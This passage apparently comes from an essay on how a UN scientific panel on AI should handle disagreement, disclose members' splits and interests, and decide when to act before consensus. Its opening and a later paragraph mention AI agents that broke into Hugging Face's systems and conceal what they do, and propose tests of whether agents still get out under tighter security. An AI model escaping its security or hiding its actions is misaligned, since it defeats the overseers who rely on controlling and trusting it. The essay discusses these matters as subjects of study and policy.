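Solomon would be less interested in the vote than in what each explanation accounts for, which the panel could set out. The idea that training gives agents goals of their own explains why they sometimes conceal what they do, while poor security explains how they got into Hugging Face's systems. Since both explain something, both deserve further work. Solomon would also look at the pressures on the panel's members, such as a job at an AI company or a career spent warning about AI. Successes are hard to count here too, because poor security and bad goals can both contribute to the same break-in. The incident might therefore count for both explanations or do little to help choose between them.

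Advocates of a division of cognitive labor would want the panel to ask who is testing each answer. One research team could give agents much tighter security and see whether they still get out. Another could change the training but not the security, and see whether the agents still hide their actions. Companies have a reason to run the first test, because better security lets them keep their training methods. The second test may need public money. The panel's mandate doesn't let it recommend grants, but it can report that few people are working on a question.

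Beatty and Moore would let the panel adopt one position as a group and publish how its members split. The panel could report that it accepts the forecast as its working view, that 28 members believe it and 12 do not, and that all 40 consider the discussion adequate. The 12 would add their reasons. The July disclaimer already does part of this by informing readers that members let sentences stand without endorsing them, but it doesn't identify the sentences.

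Publishing the split would take little time. With 30 contested claims, the panel would need 1,200 private answers. At a minute per answer, that would take each member half an hour. Choosing the claims would be harder. Bengio told the General Assembly that members had divided into seven working groups according to their expertise. If the groups were about equal in size, only five or six people drafted each chapter, and many of the other members would be judging a claim outside their field. Showing the drafting group's answers separately would help readers tell specialists' judgments from their colleagues' trust in them.

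### When waiting is the risk

Governments have to decide what to do between a panel's reports, whatever those reports say. Bengio told reporters in July that some people at AI companies expect AI to be designing its own successors within 18 months to two years, though he took no position on this. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). If those people are right, governments might see only one or two full reports before AI reaches that point.

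A government that waits for consensus is therefore making a choice. Suppose officials give equal weight to two groups of experts, one of which puts the chance of a disaster at 20% and the other at 0.1%. The average is about 10%. Suppose also that a safeguard would prevent the disaster, and that going without it when it is needed would be 49 times as bad as adopting it needlessly. Under the rule for inductive risk given earlier, the safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is above 2%, so the officials should adopt it now, despite the disagreement. If they waited until the skeptics also reached 2%, they would need evidence about twenty times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and they might not get it before the disaster.

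By the same calculation, officials should be slower to act when the remedy is expensive. If going without a needed safeguard would be only three times as bad as adopting an unneeded one, the threshold is 25% and the officials should hold off. Consensus therefore matters more for drastic measures than for cheap ones. At the July briefing, Ressa said that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also "when it acts without it".

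Making consensus a condition for action also favors whichever side doesn't have to prove its case. If governments can't regulate AI until scientists agree that it is dangerous, companies benefit from doubt. The 2025 superintelligence statement would reverse this by prohibiting development until scientists agree that it is safe, so campaigners would benefit from doubt instead. Either side could manufacture dissent, as the tobacco companies did, to keep the condition from being met.

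There is good reason to be careful about protecting dissent, because an AI company could quote a minority page as proof that the science is unsettled, and a campaign group could quote a different minority's most frightening sentence as the view of the United Nations. Publishing the vote next to each statement would make both tactics harder, and so would publishing the members' interests. The UN already requires members to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report.

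Requiring consensus doesn't prevent members from protecting a company's interests. If all 40 members must agree on every sentence, one of them can get a warning weakened in a private meeting without readers ever knowing. A member who instead has to publish an objection under their own name, with their employer listed, has less power over the report and must defend the objection publicly.
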